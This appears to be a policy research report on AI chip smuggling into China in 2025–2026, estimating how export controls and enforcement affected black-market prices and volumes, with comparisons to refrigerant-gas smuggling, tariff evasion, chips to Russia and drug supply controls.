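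Nvidia had said that its revenue forecast for the quarter to July would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, according to Fortune (2025). The documented smuggling thus replaced about an eighth of the lost sales in dollars. The share looks quite different in other units:

| Measure | Lost H20 sales | Documented smuggling | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $8 billion | $1 billion | 13% |
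| Computing power | about 98,000 H100e | 36,000–48,000 H100e | 36–49% |
| Memory | about 63 million GB | at most 3.7 million GB | at most 6% |

The computing power figure for the H20s comes from Epoch AI's conversion, and the smuggled column is calculated as if all $1 billion went on B200 servers at $420,000 to $560,000 each. A B200 provides far more computing power per dollar than an H20 but has only twice the memory. Smugglers could therefore make up much of the loss for a company that trained models, but very little for one that needed many chips to serve a chatbot.

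While the ban was in force, the price of a B200 server fell from more than 4 million yuan in mid-May to between 3 and 3.5 million in July, a drop of 13% to 25%. The ban had removed a substitute and must have increased demand for smuggled chips, so the most likely reason for the fall is a large increase in supply.

Much of that supply may have come from one supplier. American prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May. At the markups of the time, those servers would have sold there for $710 million to $940 million, which is most of what the Financial Times counted for the whole three months. If the two figures cover many of the same servers, one supplier's deliveries over a few weeks were enough to push down the price in the whole country.

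Prices had also started falling before the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries* reports that resellers in early 2025 asked at least $600,000 for a Blackwell server, at a time when Nvidia said the chips were sold out until October. New hardware is scarce everywhere at first and then gets cheaper, so some of the decline would have happened under any policy.

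At the end of the period, demand weakened too. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* says resellers noticed a dip in B200 sales once the H20 was due to return, as customers considered the lawful alternative. Weaker demand lowers both prices and sales. If sellers cut their prices only in the second half of July, the H20's expected return explains the cuts better than the earlier surge in supply. The published quotes are not dated precisely enough to settle this.

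The dip is still evidence that some buyers will consider a much slower legal chip instead of a smuggled one. The H20 had about 6% of a B200's calculating speed, yet the prospect of buying it again took customers away from smugglers. Those customers were mostly data-centre operators, smaller firms and companies already on American blacklists, since the largest technology groups avoided illicit hardware.

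In July 2025 the Commerce Department was discussing controls on chip exports to Thailand and other countries that could have come as soon as September. The licence requirement came only in November 2026, and smugglers' routes stayed open in the meantime. During that time, distributors said they had new routes through Europe. At the end of 2025 a B300 server cost only about 13% more in China than in the United States.

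### The 2026 crackdown

The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes it as an escalation, with prosecutors treating export violations as serious national security crimes. Also on 8 December, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200. Buyers who expected to get the chip legally had reason to wait. This may have kept black-market prices unusually low at the end of the year, which would make the later rise look steeper.

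Chinese customs blocked the H200 in January, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed months later that Nvidia had not sold any to Chinese companies, according to James. Prices for B300 servers had been rising since early in the year, but Pan and colleagues found that the sharp increase came after American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder on 19 March. By the end of April, the highest quote was 75% above the late-2025 price.

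The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) concludes that the arrest frightened brokers and freight companies and sharply reduced the volume of diverted hardware. That is plausible, but the article doesn't count shipments, so its evidence for lower volume is mainly the higher price. Prosecutors date the suspicious purchases in that case to 2024 and 2025, so the arrests may have stopped few deliveries still under way in March. If so, they reduced supply mainly by scaring other smugglers and making manufacturers more careful.

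Taiwan's coast guard searched 12 locations on 20 May and seized 50 servers, after the suspects had sent more than ten to Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. These figures look like an early count of the last batch in the August indictment, which covered 130 servers. Fifty is very few compared with the roughly 2,000 servers that $1 billion bought in the spring of 2025. The seizure could hardly have moved the national price on its own, though it may have discouraged others who used the same ports.

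Two other measures affected far more chips. On 31 May the Commerce Department stopped sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. An industry source cited by GMA News estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported to these subsidiaries in a year, which would be about as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in all of 2025. Those chips were for use outside China, but a company that could no longer buy them for its Malaysian data centre had more reason to look for machines in Shenzhen.

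Then in July Nvidia removed more than half of its approved buyers in Asia. *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers* (2026), a blog post by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, explains that Nvidia had previously checked only whether a shipment was going somewhere forbidden, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent could pass. Nvidia now also checks who owns the buyer. This made it harder for smugglers who rely on front companies to get servers.

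The largest price increase of the year followed these two measures. B300 quotes rose from 7 million yuan in April to about 8 million in June, then exceeded 15 million in September. Most press accounts attribute the shortage to the Supermicro arrests in March. The timing fits the summer restrictions on purchases at least as well, although dealers may have spent the spring selling stock imported before the arrests, which would have delayed the arrests' effect on prices.

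### Demand, memory and the H200

Demand for computing in China was growing very fast at the same time. Chinese models' share of the world's use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% in March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures in the Reuters report. That is more than a sixfold increase, though Reuters calls it nearly a tripling. The AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that token use in February and March was up to six or seven times as high as in December.

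Demand for chips inside China rose by less than token counts suggest. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and American and European companies run them on their own machines. Chinese companies also served some customers from rented data centres abroad, and engineers keep getting more tokens from the same chip. Demand must still have risen a great deal, and a price rise caused by demand would normally attract more smuggling.

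Rents outside China offer a rough way to separate the effect of a worldwide shortage from that of a Chinese one. The Liquid Compute index of B300 rents rose by 70% between November 2025 and its peak the following autumn. If the price of a server in China had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 4 million to 6.8 million yuan, but quotes in October were above 17 million. Worldwide demand could therefore account for about a fifth of the increase, and the remaining 10 million yuan has to come from conditions in China.

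Demand may still explain part of that remainder, because Chinese companies could not respond to higher rents by ordering from Nvidia. Their main alternative was Huawei, whose Ascend 950PR chip came out in March. Its output was limited and its software was much less mature than Nvidia's, according to James.

Higher memory prices explain little of the growing gap between the two countries' prices for a B300 server. Memory prices rose everywhere, so they should have raised the American price too, but that price rose by only about $50,000 between late 2025 and April, while the gap grew by almost $400,000. Memory may have had some indirect effect, since one trader said that rising component costs made it harder to switch away from Nvidia.

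The H200 stalemate is a stronger explanation for the B300's price rise. Reuters' sources named it as a cause, and the H20's return in July 2025 had shown that a lawful chip can draw customers away from smugglers. The first H200s entered China in August 2026, but B300 prices kept rising, probably because so few H200s arrived. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by early November.

Reduced supply was most likely the main cause of the 2026 price increase, with growing demand a secondary cause. Dealers ran out of stock, and buyers turned to five-year-old A100 servers, whose price tripled. But the same things would also have happened if smugglers had delivered as many chips as before to many more buyers. Nobody has counted deliveries, so volume may have held steady for part of the year.

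### The November 2026 rule

Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals to Chinese companies before the US government did. Udinmwen and Downing reported that in early November it told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. One reaction was that this "will definitely hurt business." A cloud company earning $100 million a year from Chinese customers and $50 million from others would have to find another $54 million of non-Chinese business or cut its Chinese revenue to $48 million.

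*New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November as an interim final rule. Agencies use this form to put a rule into force before they consider public comments. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) argues that the threshold is so low that the rule covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers. She adds that the rule also affects Nvidia's competitors, because chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence for chips designed in China or in the four Southeast Asian countries that the rule covers.

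Nvidia went further than the rule, which would have let it apply for licences. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear at first whether the halt would last, but Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described it on 1 December as temporary.

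Within days, prices inside and outside China moved in opposite directions. Outside China, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, and rents dipped. Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the surge came directly from the new rule, and according to Stan, one seller gave the rule as its reason. Data centres in Asia looked for American tenants. Liquid Compute's chief executive said they were "trying to broker it into the US". Inside China, rents rose and the asking price of a B300 server went from $2.8 million to between $3 million and $3.4 million.

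A shift in demand explains both movements. Chinese companies still needed computing, but the rule stopped many of them from renting it abroad, which left machines idle in Malaysia and sent customers back to Shenzhen. The new licence requirement for shipments to Southeast Asia should also raise the price in China over time, but by reducing the supply of smuggled chips rather than by increasing demand for them.

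Between 80% and 90% of the increase in Shenzhen prices since late 2025 had happened by early November, before the rule, so the rule's effect was small by comparison. Even the rest of the increase may have had other causes, since Nvidia's quota, the blacklisting of Megaspeed and the halt in shipments all came in the same month. Rents abroad peaked in October, so some of their decline may also have preceded the rule.

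The unwanted B300s outside China are an obvious source for smugglers, but not a very large one. If sellers had 5,000 of them, that would equal about 12,500 H100e, or nine or ten days of smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025. More may come up for sale, because existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or reduce their Chinese business.

One offer raises doubts about how easily these servers can reach China. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that the reseller was seeking buyers in Russia. Russia is also under American export controls, so the reseller was evidently not avoiding illegal sales. But if it could have moved the servers to Shenzhen and sold them there for $3 million each, it should not have needed Russian buyers. Perhaps it considered the route to China too dangerous, Russians were offering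 similar prices, or few people in Shenzhen actually paid $3 million. Some Shenzhen dealers also sell to Russians and Iranians, so China is not always the final destination.

### Price, enforcement and volume together

The break-even loss rate, the share of shipments a smuggler could lose and still cover the purchase cost, rose from 11% to 82% in about a year. The table uses the top B300 quotes for April and June 2026 and $3 million for late November. It uses an American price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards.

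| Date | Changes since the previous row | Servers that one sale would pay for | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | – | 1.1 | 11% |
| April 2026 | Supermicro indictment, H200 stalemate | 1.8 | 45% |
| June 2026 | Taiwanese seizure, end of sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | 2.1 | 53% |
| September 2026 | Nvidia's removal of Asian buyers, first H200 deliveries | 4.0 | 75% |
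| Early November 2026 | Nvidia's 51% quota | 5.1 | 80% |
| Late November 2026 | Remote-access rule, halt of shipments to four countries | 5.5 | 82% |

In late 2025, smugglers could afford to lose very few servers. A smuggler who bought servers for $500,000 each and lost 9% of shipments, roughly the share by value that authorities seized in the known cases, had to sell each delivered server for $549,000 to recover the purchase price. Servers sold for about $565,000, and the $16,000 difference would not have covered freight, let alone compensated for the risk of prison. Smugglers must have been losing fewer servers or buying them for less than $500,000, and they cannot have been very afraid of arrest.

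A year later, seizures could not explain the price. For them to do so, smugglers would have had to lose about 445 servers for every 100 they delivered. The largest seizure in the Taiwanese case was 56 servers, and no authority has reported losses close to what that ratio would require.

Difficulty in buying servers is a better explanation. The break-even calculation assumes that a smuggler can get a B300 server for $550,000, but a front company that Nvidia has removed from its list cannot buy one at that price. Suppose a smuggler loses 10% of shipments and needs $200,000 per purchased server to cover handling and personal risk. At a selling price of $3 million, the smuggler could pay up to $2.5 million for a server and still break even. Much of the premium would then go to whoever still has access to the hardware, such as an approved buyer willing to resell.

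This also helps explain why the earlier restrictions had different results. In 2023 and in April 2025, the United States closed a lawful route into China, which pushed buyers towards smugglers. Smugglers could still order servers through Southeast Asian companies, and volume grew while prices fell. In 2026 buyers again lost lawful options, but prosecutors and Nvidia also made it harder for smugglers to obtain servers, and prices rose.

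The 82% figure therefore overstates how much loss most smugglers could bear. It is accurate for those who can still buy at the normal price, including anyone who buys one of the unwanted B300s in Malaysia for about what it originally cost. These buyers had a stronger incentive to smuggle in late November 2026 than at any earlier time on record. If many of them act on it, Shenzhen prices should fall in early 2027 even if the rules are not relaxed. But if prices stay high while machines sit idle in Malaysia, fear or border controls must be stopping the trade.

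### Why there is no reliable elasticity

The closest available substitute for a price elasticity is a comparison of 2024 and 2025 as whole years. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, while the price per H100e fell from about $48,000 to $25,000. Nobody can calculate an elasticity for 2026, because there is no estimate of how many chips smugglers delivered that year. For the H20 ban, the change in price is known, but reporters did not count sales in the months before it.

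If demand had stayed the same, buyers' response to the lower price would account for all of the growth, and the elasticity would be −1.7:

ln(480 ÷ 159) ÷ ln(25 ÷ 48) ≈ −1.7

But demand also grew, partly because of the H20 ban. The more demand grew, the less of the increase was due to the lower price.

| Growth in demand at a constant price, 2024 to 2025 | Implied price elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | −1.7 |
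| 50% | −1.1 |
| 100% | −0.6 |
| 200% | about 0 |

The 2025 evidence is thus consistent with any value from 0 to −1.7, and errors in the volumes widen that range. If smuggling grew fivefold instead of threefold, the figure for unchanged demand would be −2.5. Because the range includes values on both sides of −1, it is unclear whether tougher enforcement would raise or lower buyers' total spending.

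The range of elasticities is too wide to show much about how sales changed in 2026. The asking price of a B300 server rose about 5.3-fold between late 2025 and late November 2026. If demand had not changed, sales would have fallen by 94% at an elasticity of −1.7, by 63% at −0.6 and not at all at 0. If demand rose, the falls would have been smaller, and at an elasticity of 0 smugglers would have sold more chips than the year before.

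## Black markets in other goods under quotas, bans and sanctions

Nobody has counted the chips that smugglers delivered in 2026, so the chip trade cannot be used to work out how volume responds to price and enforcement. Officials and researchers have estimated volume, price and enforcement for a few other goods. Refrigerant gases are the closest match to chips because governments have capped their supply and lowered the cap in steps.

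### CFCs in the United States

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and car air conditioners, but they damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, the United States and other rich countries stopped producing and importing CFCs for domestic use at the start of 1996, while poorer countries could continue until 2010. Americans could still use up old stock, and owners of older cars kept buying CFCs because equipment designed for them could not run on the replacement gases.

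In 1997 a 13.5-kilogram cylinder cost $500 in the United States and usually less than $35 elsewhere, according to Inter Press Service. Minnesota Daily gives similar prices of under $2 a pound in Mexico or India and $13 to $20 on the American black market. A smuggler who paid $2 a pound could have lost 85% to 90% of the goods and still covered the purchase cost. The equivalent figure for a B300 server was 82% in late November 2026.

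Part of the gap was tax. By October 1994, a federal excise tax on CFCs exceeded 200% of their production cost, according to ACHR News, a trade paper for the cooling industry. A pound that cost $2 to make would therefore have cost at least $6 with tax. Scarcity probably accounted for much of the remaining gap.

American officials estimated that smugglers brought in 20 million pounds (about 9,000 tonnes) in a single year. The authorities had confiscated 1.5 million pounds, so they intercepted at most 7.5%, or a smaller share if those seizures were spread over several years. One operation in Miami seized more than 1 million pounds and led to 17 convictions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. A customs agent there said smugglers had learned to "try it someplace else", which suggests that some of the trade moved to other ports.

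Estimates for the whole world are rougher. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the illegal trade was worth $500 million a year by the mid-1990s, according to The Japan Times (2024). *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from EFCTC, the association of Europe's fluorocarbon producers, cites an estimate of up to 38,000 tonnes a year, or 20% of legal trade. Together these figures imply a price of $13 a kilogram, less than half the lowest American black-market price. Either smugglers sold most of the gas in cheaper markets or one of the figures is wrong.

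### HFCs in the European Union

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so since 2015 the EU has required producers and importers to hold a quota. The EU measures the quota in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts different gases on one scale, much as H100e does for chips. One kilogram of HFC-404A, a supermarket refrigerant, counts as 3.9 tonnes. The total quota fell from 170.3 million tonnes (Mt) in 2017 to 101.2 Mt in 2018, a cut of 41%.

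Prices jumped before the cut took effect, as companies stockpiled. In spring 2018 HFC-410A, a gas for air conditioners, cost roughly nine times as much as in 2014, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Doors wide open* (2019). The agency is a campaign group, but these prices come from a survey that a consultancy ran for the European Commission. HFC-404A peaked in early 2018 at about 12 times its 2014 price and fell to about ten times within two quarters. The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) gives a smaller increase, with prices reaching four to six times their earlier level. By 2025 prices were again around ten times as high as in 2014, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026).

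Smuggled refrigerant gas sells in Europe for less than legal gas, whereas smuggled chips sell in China for more than the legal American price. Companies can trade quota, so its price shows how much scarcity adds to the price of legal gas. In mid-2025 quota cost about €16 per tonne of CO2e, or €62 for a kilogram of HFC-404A. Service companies paid €80 a kilogram for legal HFC-404A, which leaves €18 for the gas itself, transport and the seller's margin.

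Italian companies that the Environmental Investigation Agency suspected of illegal trading offered HFC-404A for an average of €38. If they paid €18 for it, they could have lost 53% of their supplies and still broken even. Prices in Facebook advertisements in Poland averaged €18.50 to €21, barely above the cost without quota. Competition may have eliminated most of the smugglers' margin there, or some sellers may have been offering fake gas.

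The price rise also gives a rough elasticity of demand. The 2018 quota was 37% below the baseline, which was average use in 2009–2012. If supply fell by 37% while the price rose ninefold, the elasticity was

ln(0.63) ÷ ln(9) ≈ −0.2

With a fivefold price rise, the middle of the Commission's range, the elasticity was about −0.3. If smugglers added 34 Mt, the highest estimate initially published, supply fell by only 16% and the elasticity was about −0.1. Stockpiles make all these values uncertain, but buyers clearly cut back little in the short run. Owners of existing cooling systems had to refill or replace them.

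### How much of Europe's gas was illegal

Estimates for 2018 range from 16% to 42% of the quota. The lowest comes from *Doors wide open*, for which the Environmental Investigation Agency took 2018 imports, subtracted exports and exempt uses, and added production and the gas inside imported equipment. The total was 117.5 Mt, which is 16.3 Mt over the quota. The agency used 2017 production figures because those for 2018 did not yet exist.

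The European Commission repeated the calculation once companies had reported their 2018 data. Production was 35.3 Mt instead of 49.6 Mt, and the total was 100.2 Mt, just under the quota, so the calculation no longer showed an excess. This total was based on company reports and did not include undeclared gas. The Commission accepted that smugglers were also bringing in such gas, but considered the amount impossible to quantify.

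Producers gave higher estimates. The manufacturer Chemours claimed that 22.5 Mt entered illegally in 2018. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020) raised the figure to as much as 34 Mt, using trade records that the consultancy Oxera had compiled. About 19 Mt of this was the gap between China's recorded exports to the EU and the EU's recorded imports from China, according to Cooling Post's *Illegal imports a third of the European F-gas quota*. The other 15 Mt was gas that China had sent to neighbouring countries beyond what their own growth could explain. EFCTC later corrected its data and put the total for 2018 and 2019 at up to 73 Mt, according to Cooling Post's *Illegal refrigerant market hit 31MtCO2e in 2019*.

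| Estimate | Year | Illegal gas | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Investigation Agency, 2019 | 2018 | 16.3 Mt | 16% of the quota |
| Chemours | 2018 | 22.5 Mt | 22% of the quota |
| EFCTC, 2020 | 2018 | up to 34 Mt | 33% of the quota |
| EFCTC, revised | 2018 | up to 42 Mt (implied) | 42% of the quota |
| EFCTC | 2019 | up to 31 Mt | about 30% of the quota |
| Government of Hessen, Germany | 2019 | – | 25% of HFC-134a in car repair shops |

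The Chinese export records are a weak basis for the high estimates. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Europe's most chilling crime*, from 2021, found that China had recorded 120,751 tonnes of exports to the EU in 2018, against 54,955 tonnes of recorded imports. At the average warming effect per tonne of that year's imports, the difference would equal about 112 Mt CO2e, more than the entire legal quota. But the records already differed by nearly 6,000 tonnes in 2016, when prices had hardly risen and smugglers had little to gain. Exporters may name the wrong destination, and the customs categories include other chemicals. The producers lose sales to smugglers, so they have an interest in a high figure.

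Hessen's survey of repair shops is better evidence because it does not depend on trade records, but it covers only one gas in one region. Its 25% figure is within the range given in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal refrigerant gases imported into the EU inside products*, which estimates that illegal bulk gas equals 20% to 30% of legal trade.

Air measurements provide another check, since legal and smuggled gas both leak. De Longueville, Melo and colleagues (2026) combined readings from eleven stations with models of how wind carries the gases in *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models*. Emissions in north-western Europe fell 27%, from about 40 Mt in 2016 to 29 Mt in 2023. The quota fell by about half over the same period, but equipment leaks for years after it is filled, so emissions lag behind sales. The decline shows that smuggling did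 not cancel out the cap in that region, but the region excludes Italy, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania, where much of the smuggling takes place.

For one gas, the HFC-404A ingredient HFC-143a, measured emissions in 2023 were 5.1 Mt, while governments reported 3.4 Mt. Unreported imports could explain the difference, but so could errors in France's inventory, which accounts for most of it.

### What enforcement did to the gas trade

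Early penalties were very low. In March 2018 Polish customs officers caught people smuggling HFC-134a in cars and fined them 15% to 21% of its market value. A Polish environmental group says the officers then sent the cars back to Ukraine with the gas still in them. If smugglers bought the gas for €18 a kilogram and sold it for €38, a 20% fine would be €7.60 a kilogram, and smuggling would be profitable as long as officers caught fewer than 72% of shipments.

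Under the EU's 2024 regulation, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than five times the value of the gas. A fine of €190 and the loss of the goods would wipe out the same smuggler's profit if officers caught only 9% of shipments. But courts may impose much less than the maximum.

Reported seizures of smuggled gas rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 tonnes in 2024. The increase could reflect more smuggling, better policing or both. If illegal trade equals 20% to 30% of a legal market of 43 Mt CO2e, and a tonne of smuggled gas counts as 2,000 tonnes of CO2e, smugglers bring in 4,300 to 6,500 tonnes a year. The 2024 seizures would then be 10% to 16% of the illegal trade. The Environmental Investigation Agency recorded comparatively few seizures for 2025, possibly because reports arrive late. EFCTC (2026) counted around 450 to 550 tonnes seized by the second quarter of 2026.

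Enforcement has clearly changed smugglers' routes and methods, but its effect on how much they bring in is less clear. Romania became an important entry point by 2021, after Poland and Bulgaria tightened checks, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024). Traders also began to label HFCs as a newer gas that needs no quota. The head of the EU's anti-fraud office told Cooling Post that a seizure often reduces illegal activity in the country where it happens, while smugglers switch routes. Since the 2024 regulation, sellers have offered the strongest greenhouse gases less openly, but some now pass off new gas as recycled.

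The illegal trade shows some signs of decline. In the group's industry surveys, the share of respondents who knew of or suspected illegal trade fell from 83% in 2018 to 66% in 2021. The share who had seen or been offered gas in illegal disposable cylinders fell from 72% to 37%. Only 18 people or companies answered the first survey and 30 the second. Any decline will be harder to sustain in 2027, when the quota falls from 43 Mt to about 22 Mt.

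### Measuring evasion by comparing trade records

A trader who evades an import tax lies to the country that charges it but has little reason to lie to the country the goods leave. Fisman and Wei (2001), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this difference to study trade from Hong Kong to China. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2004. For each product, they calculated

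evasion gap = ln(exports recorded in Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded in China)

They then compared the gap with the Chinese tax rate on each product, using 1998 data. Each extra percentage point of tax increased evasion by about 3%. Changes between 1997 and 1998 gave a similar result, so the link is not only due to highly taxed products being easier to hide.

Suppose Hong Kong records $100 million of exports to China of a product taxed at 30%, and China records $80 million of imports. Raising the tax to 40% would multiply the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports by e^0.3, or 1.35, so China would record $59 million. Its tax revenue would fall from $24 million to $23.7 million despite the higher rate.

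Evasion rose dramatically once tax rates passed the median of 34%, according to *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), NBER's summary of the study. Fisman and Wei also found larger gaps for products when similar products had low taxes, which suggests that importers declared one product as another. Refrigerant smugglers do the same when they relabel HFCs.

The method measures changes in evasion better than its level. Export and import records differ for innocent reasons, such as freight costs or goods still at sea. If those differences are similar for products with high and low taxes, they do not distort the link between the gap and the tax rate. But treating the whole gap as smuggling, as the gas producers did with Chinese exports, wrongly includes those innocent differences.

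In a follow-up with Peter Moustakerski, Fisman and Wei studied entrepôt trade, in which goods pass through an intermediate port on the way to their buyer. The higher China's tariff on a product, the larger the share of other countries' exports to China that went through Hong Kong, even though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. They attributed this to Hong Kong middlemen who specialised in evasion. Refrigerants show a similar pattern in Turkey, which recorded 276 tonnes of HFC exports to Romania in 2020, while Romania recorded 9.2 tonnes of imports.

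For chips, the exporter has the incentive to lie instead of the importer, so the Malaysian server gap appears as missing exports, not missing imports. The 3% figure does not carry over to a large premium. If a 400% premium worked like a 400% tax, the formula would multiply the ratio by more than 160,000. Export controls also differ from tariffs because an importer can comply with a tariff by paying it, but no payment makes a B300 lawful for a Chinese buyer.

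### Chips for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners restricted sales of chips that Russia could use in weapons. Customs data in the Asia Business Daily's *Russia bypasses China to import $1 trillion worth of US semiconductors* show that Russia imported roughly $1.1 billion worth of chips in the rest of that year, three times as much as before the invasion, and that about three-quarters of the American chips came through Hong Kong and mainland China. The figure in the headline is about a thousand times too high. Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia doubled to around $400 million in 2022, according to Free Russia Foundation figures in Carnegie Endowment (2023).

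The US Commerce Department nevertheless estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70% (The Moscow Times, 2024). If the value of imports tripled while the quantity fell by 70%, Russia would have been paying ten times as much per chip. An average increase that large is hard to believe, so the two figures probably cover different goods or periods. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, find several signs of higher procurement costs but also note that sources disagree about the scale of imports. Without reliable quantities, import values can't be used to calculate a markup.

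By 2023 the overall effect of sanctions looked small. In the first ten months of that year, Russia imported $8.77 billion worth of the goods that Ukraine's allies consider most important for weapons, only 10% less than before sanctions, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024). But the 10% is a fall in value, and the quantity may have fallen further. If prices had risen by half, for example, the quantity would have fallen by 40%.

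Later records became less informative as smugglers adapted. Russia's recorded imports of Intel and AMD processors fell 93%, from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024. But the computer maker Rikor told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that it alone had bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30% more than in 2023, according to TechSpot. Some of these may have come from existing stock or other manufacturers, but suppliers were evidently relabelling processors or hiding them in broader customs categories, so actual imports fell much less than the records show.

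Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives three reasons why chips still reached Russia despite the controls: Russian weapons use ordinary chips from consumer products, traders in third countries supply them, and governments such as those of China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates ignore the sanctions. Hong Kong also places no restrictions of its own on Russian companies, which can set up there freely, according to StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026). The reasons involving traders and governments also apply to AI chips, but the first does not, because a B300 has few lawful uses outside data centres and is not sold in consumer products.

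### Drug enforcement and prices

Evidence on drugs comes closest to a before-and-after test of a supply shock. Harsher punishment of American cocaine sellers did not keep cocaine prices high. Cutting off the supply of ingredients for another drug worked better, but only briefly.

In 1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines, a stand-in for consumption, halved. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly recovered within 18 months, as producers found other sources of the chemicals.

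The price of a B300 server was still rising eight months after the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. New restrictions followed the indictment, and smugglers who lose access to Nvidia's servers have no other manufacturer to turn to, whereas methamphetamine producers could switch ingredients.

### How the goods differ from AI chips

| Good | Makers | Bulk | Traceability | Support from the maker | Destination state |
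|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia designs most, TSMC makes them | About 140 kg for a $550,000 server | Serial numbers | Useful, but Nvidia refuses it for diverted systems | China tolerates resale and limits some imports |
| CFCs and HFCs | Chemical plants in several countries | About half a million euros for 14 tonnes of HFC-404A | Gas can change cylinders and labels | None needed | US and EU prosecute |
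| Goods in the Hong Kong study | Many | Varied | Usually low | Varied | China wants the tax |
| Ordinary chips for Russia | Many | Small enough to hide in a parcel | Low after several resales | Little needed | Russia wants the goods |
| Illegal drugs | Many small producers | Small | None | None needed | Prosecutes |

AI chips should be easier to control than any of the other goods because few companies make them. Nvidia could drop half its Asian buyers in one summer, but no single company could do that in the refrigerant trade. Serial numbers also help, if someone checks them. In Hessen, 68% of the repair shops did not know whether their refrigerant came under a quota, and in most of the EU nobody further down the supply chain has to prove that it did.

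Chip smugglers have an advantage over HFC smugglers because their goods are much less bulky for the same value. In 2025 Italian officers seized 14 tonnes of HFCs in a single case. At €38 a kilogram, that much HFC-404A would be worth about €530,000, roughly the US price of one B300 server, which fits on a pallet. Inspectors looking for chips therefore have far fewer boxes to find, so an interception rate of 10% to 16% for gas could be too high for chips.

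Chip smugglers also benefit from the destination state's attitude. Officials in Hessen could visit repair shops and ask about the gas on the shelf, and Italian police can raid a warehouse years after a shipment crossed the border. American investigators have no such access to a data centre in China. The Russian case is closer to the chip trade in this respect. Recorded imports fell by 93%, while at least one large buyer said its supplies were growing.

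## What the evidence predicts about leakage under a global cap

Today's smugglers buy chips in a large legal market abroad and sell them in China. Under a global cap, the legal supply would be small, so the legal price would rise in every country. If buyers everywhere could bid for the same chips, prices would differ less between countries, and smugglers would earn less by moving chips across borders. But the gap between a chip's price and the cost of making it would grow, which would increase the incentive to break the rules in other ways.

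### Which price gap rewards which kind of leakage

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the goods it sold cost it about 27% of their price. At that rate, a $550,000 B300 server would cost about $150,000 to produce. The real cost is probably higher, because the margin is a company-wide average and the server's price also covers parts and assembly by firms that earn much less on each sale.

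Suppose that a cap multiplies the lawful price of this server by two, five or ten, and that black-market buyers pay 20% more than the lawful price because they are barred from buying or want chips that inspectors don't know about. The table gives the seller's gain on each server before handling costs and penalties, with the break-even loss rate in brackets.

| Server | Cost to the seller | Price doubles | Price rises fivefold | Price rises tenfold |
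|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, and the owner could resell it lawfully | the new lawful price | $0.22m (17%) | $0.55m (17%) | $1.1m (17%) |
| Permitted, but the owner could lawfully get only $550,000 for it | $550,000 | $0.77m (58%) | $2.75m (83%) | $6.05m (92%) |
| Unrecorded | $150,000 | $1.17m (89%) | $3.15m (95%) | $6.45m (98%) |

An owner who diverts a permitted server gives up a lawful sale, so the gain is only the difference between the black-market and lawful prices. The break-even loss rate therefore stays at 17% however high the price goes. The gain in dollars still grows, which makes it easier to pay bribes or accept the risk of prison.

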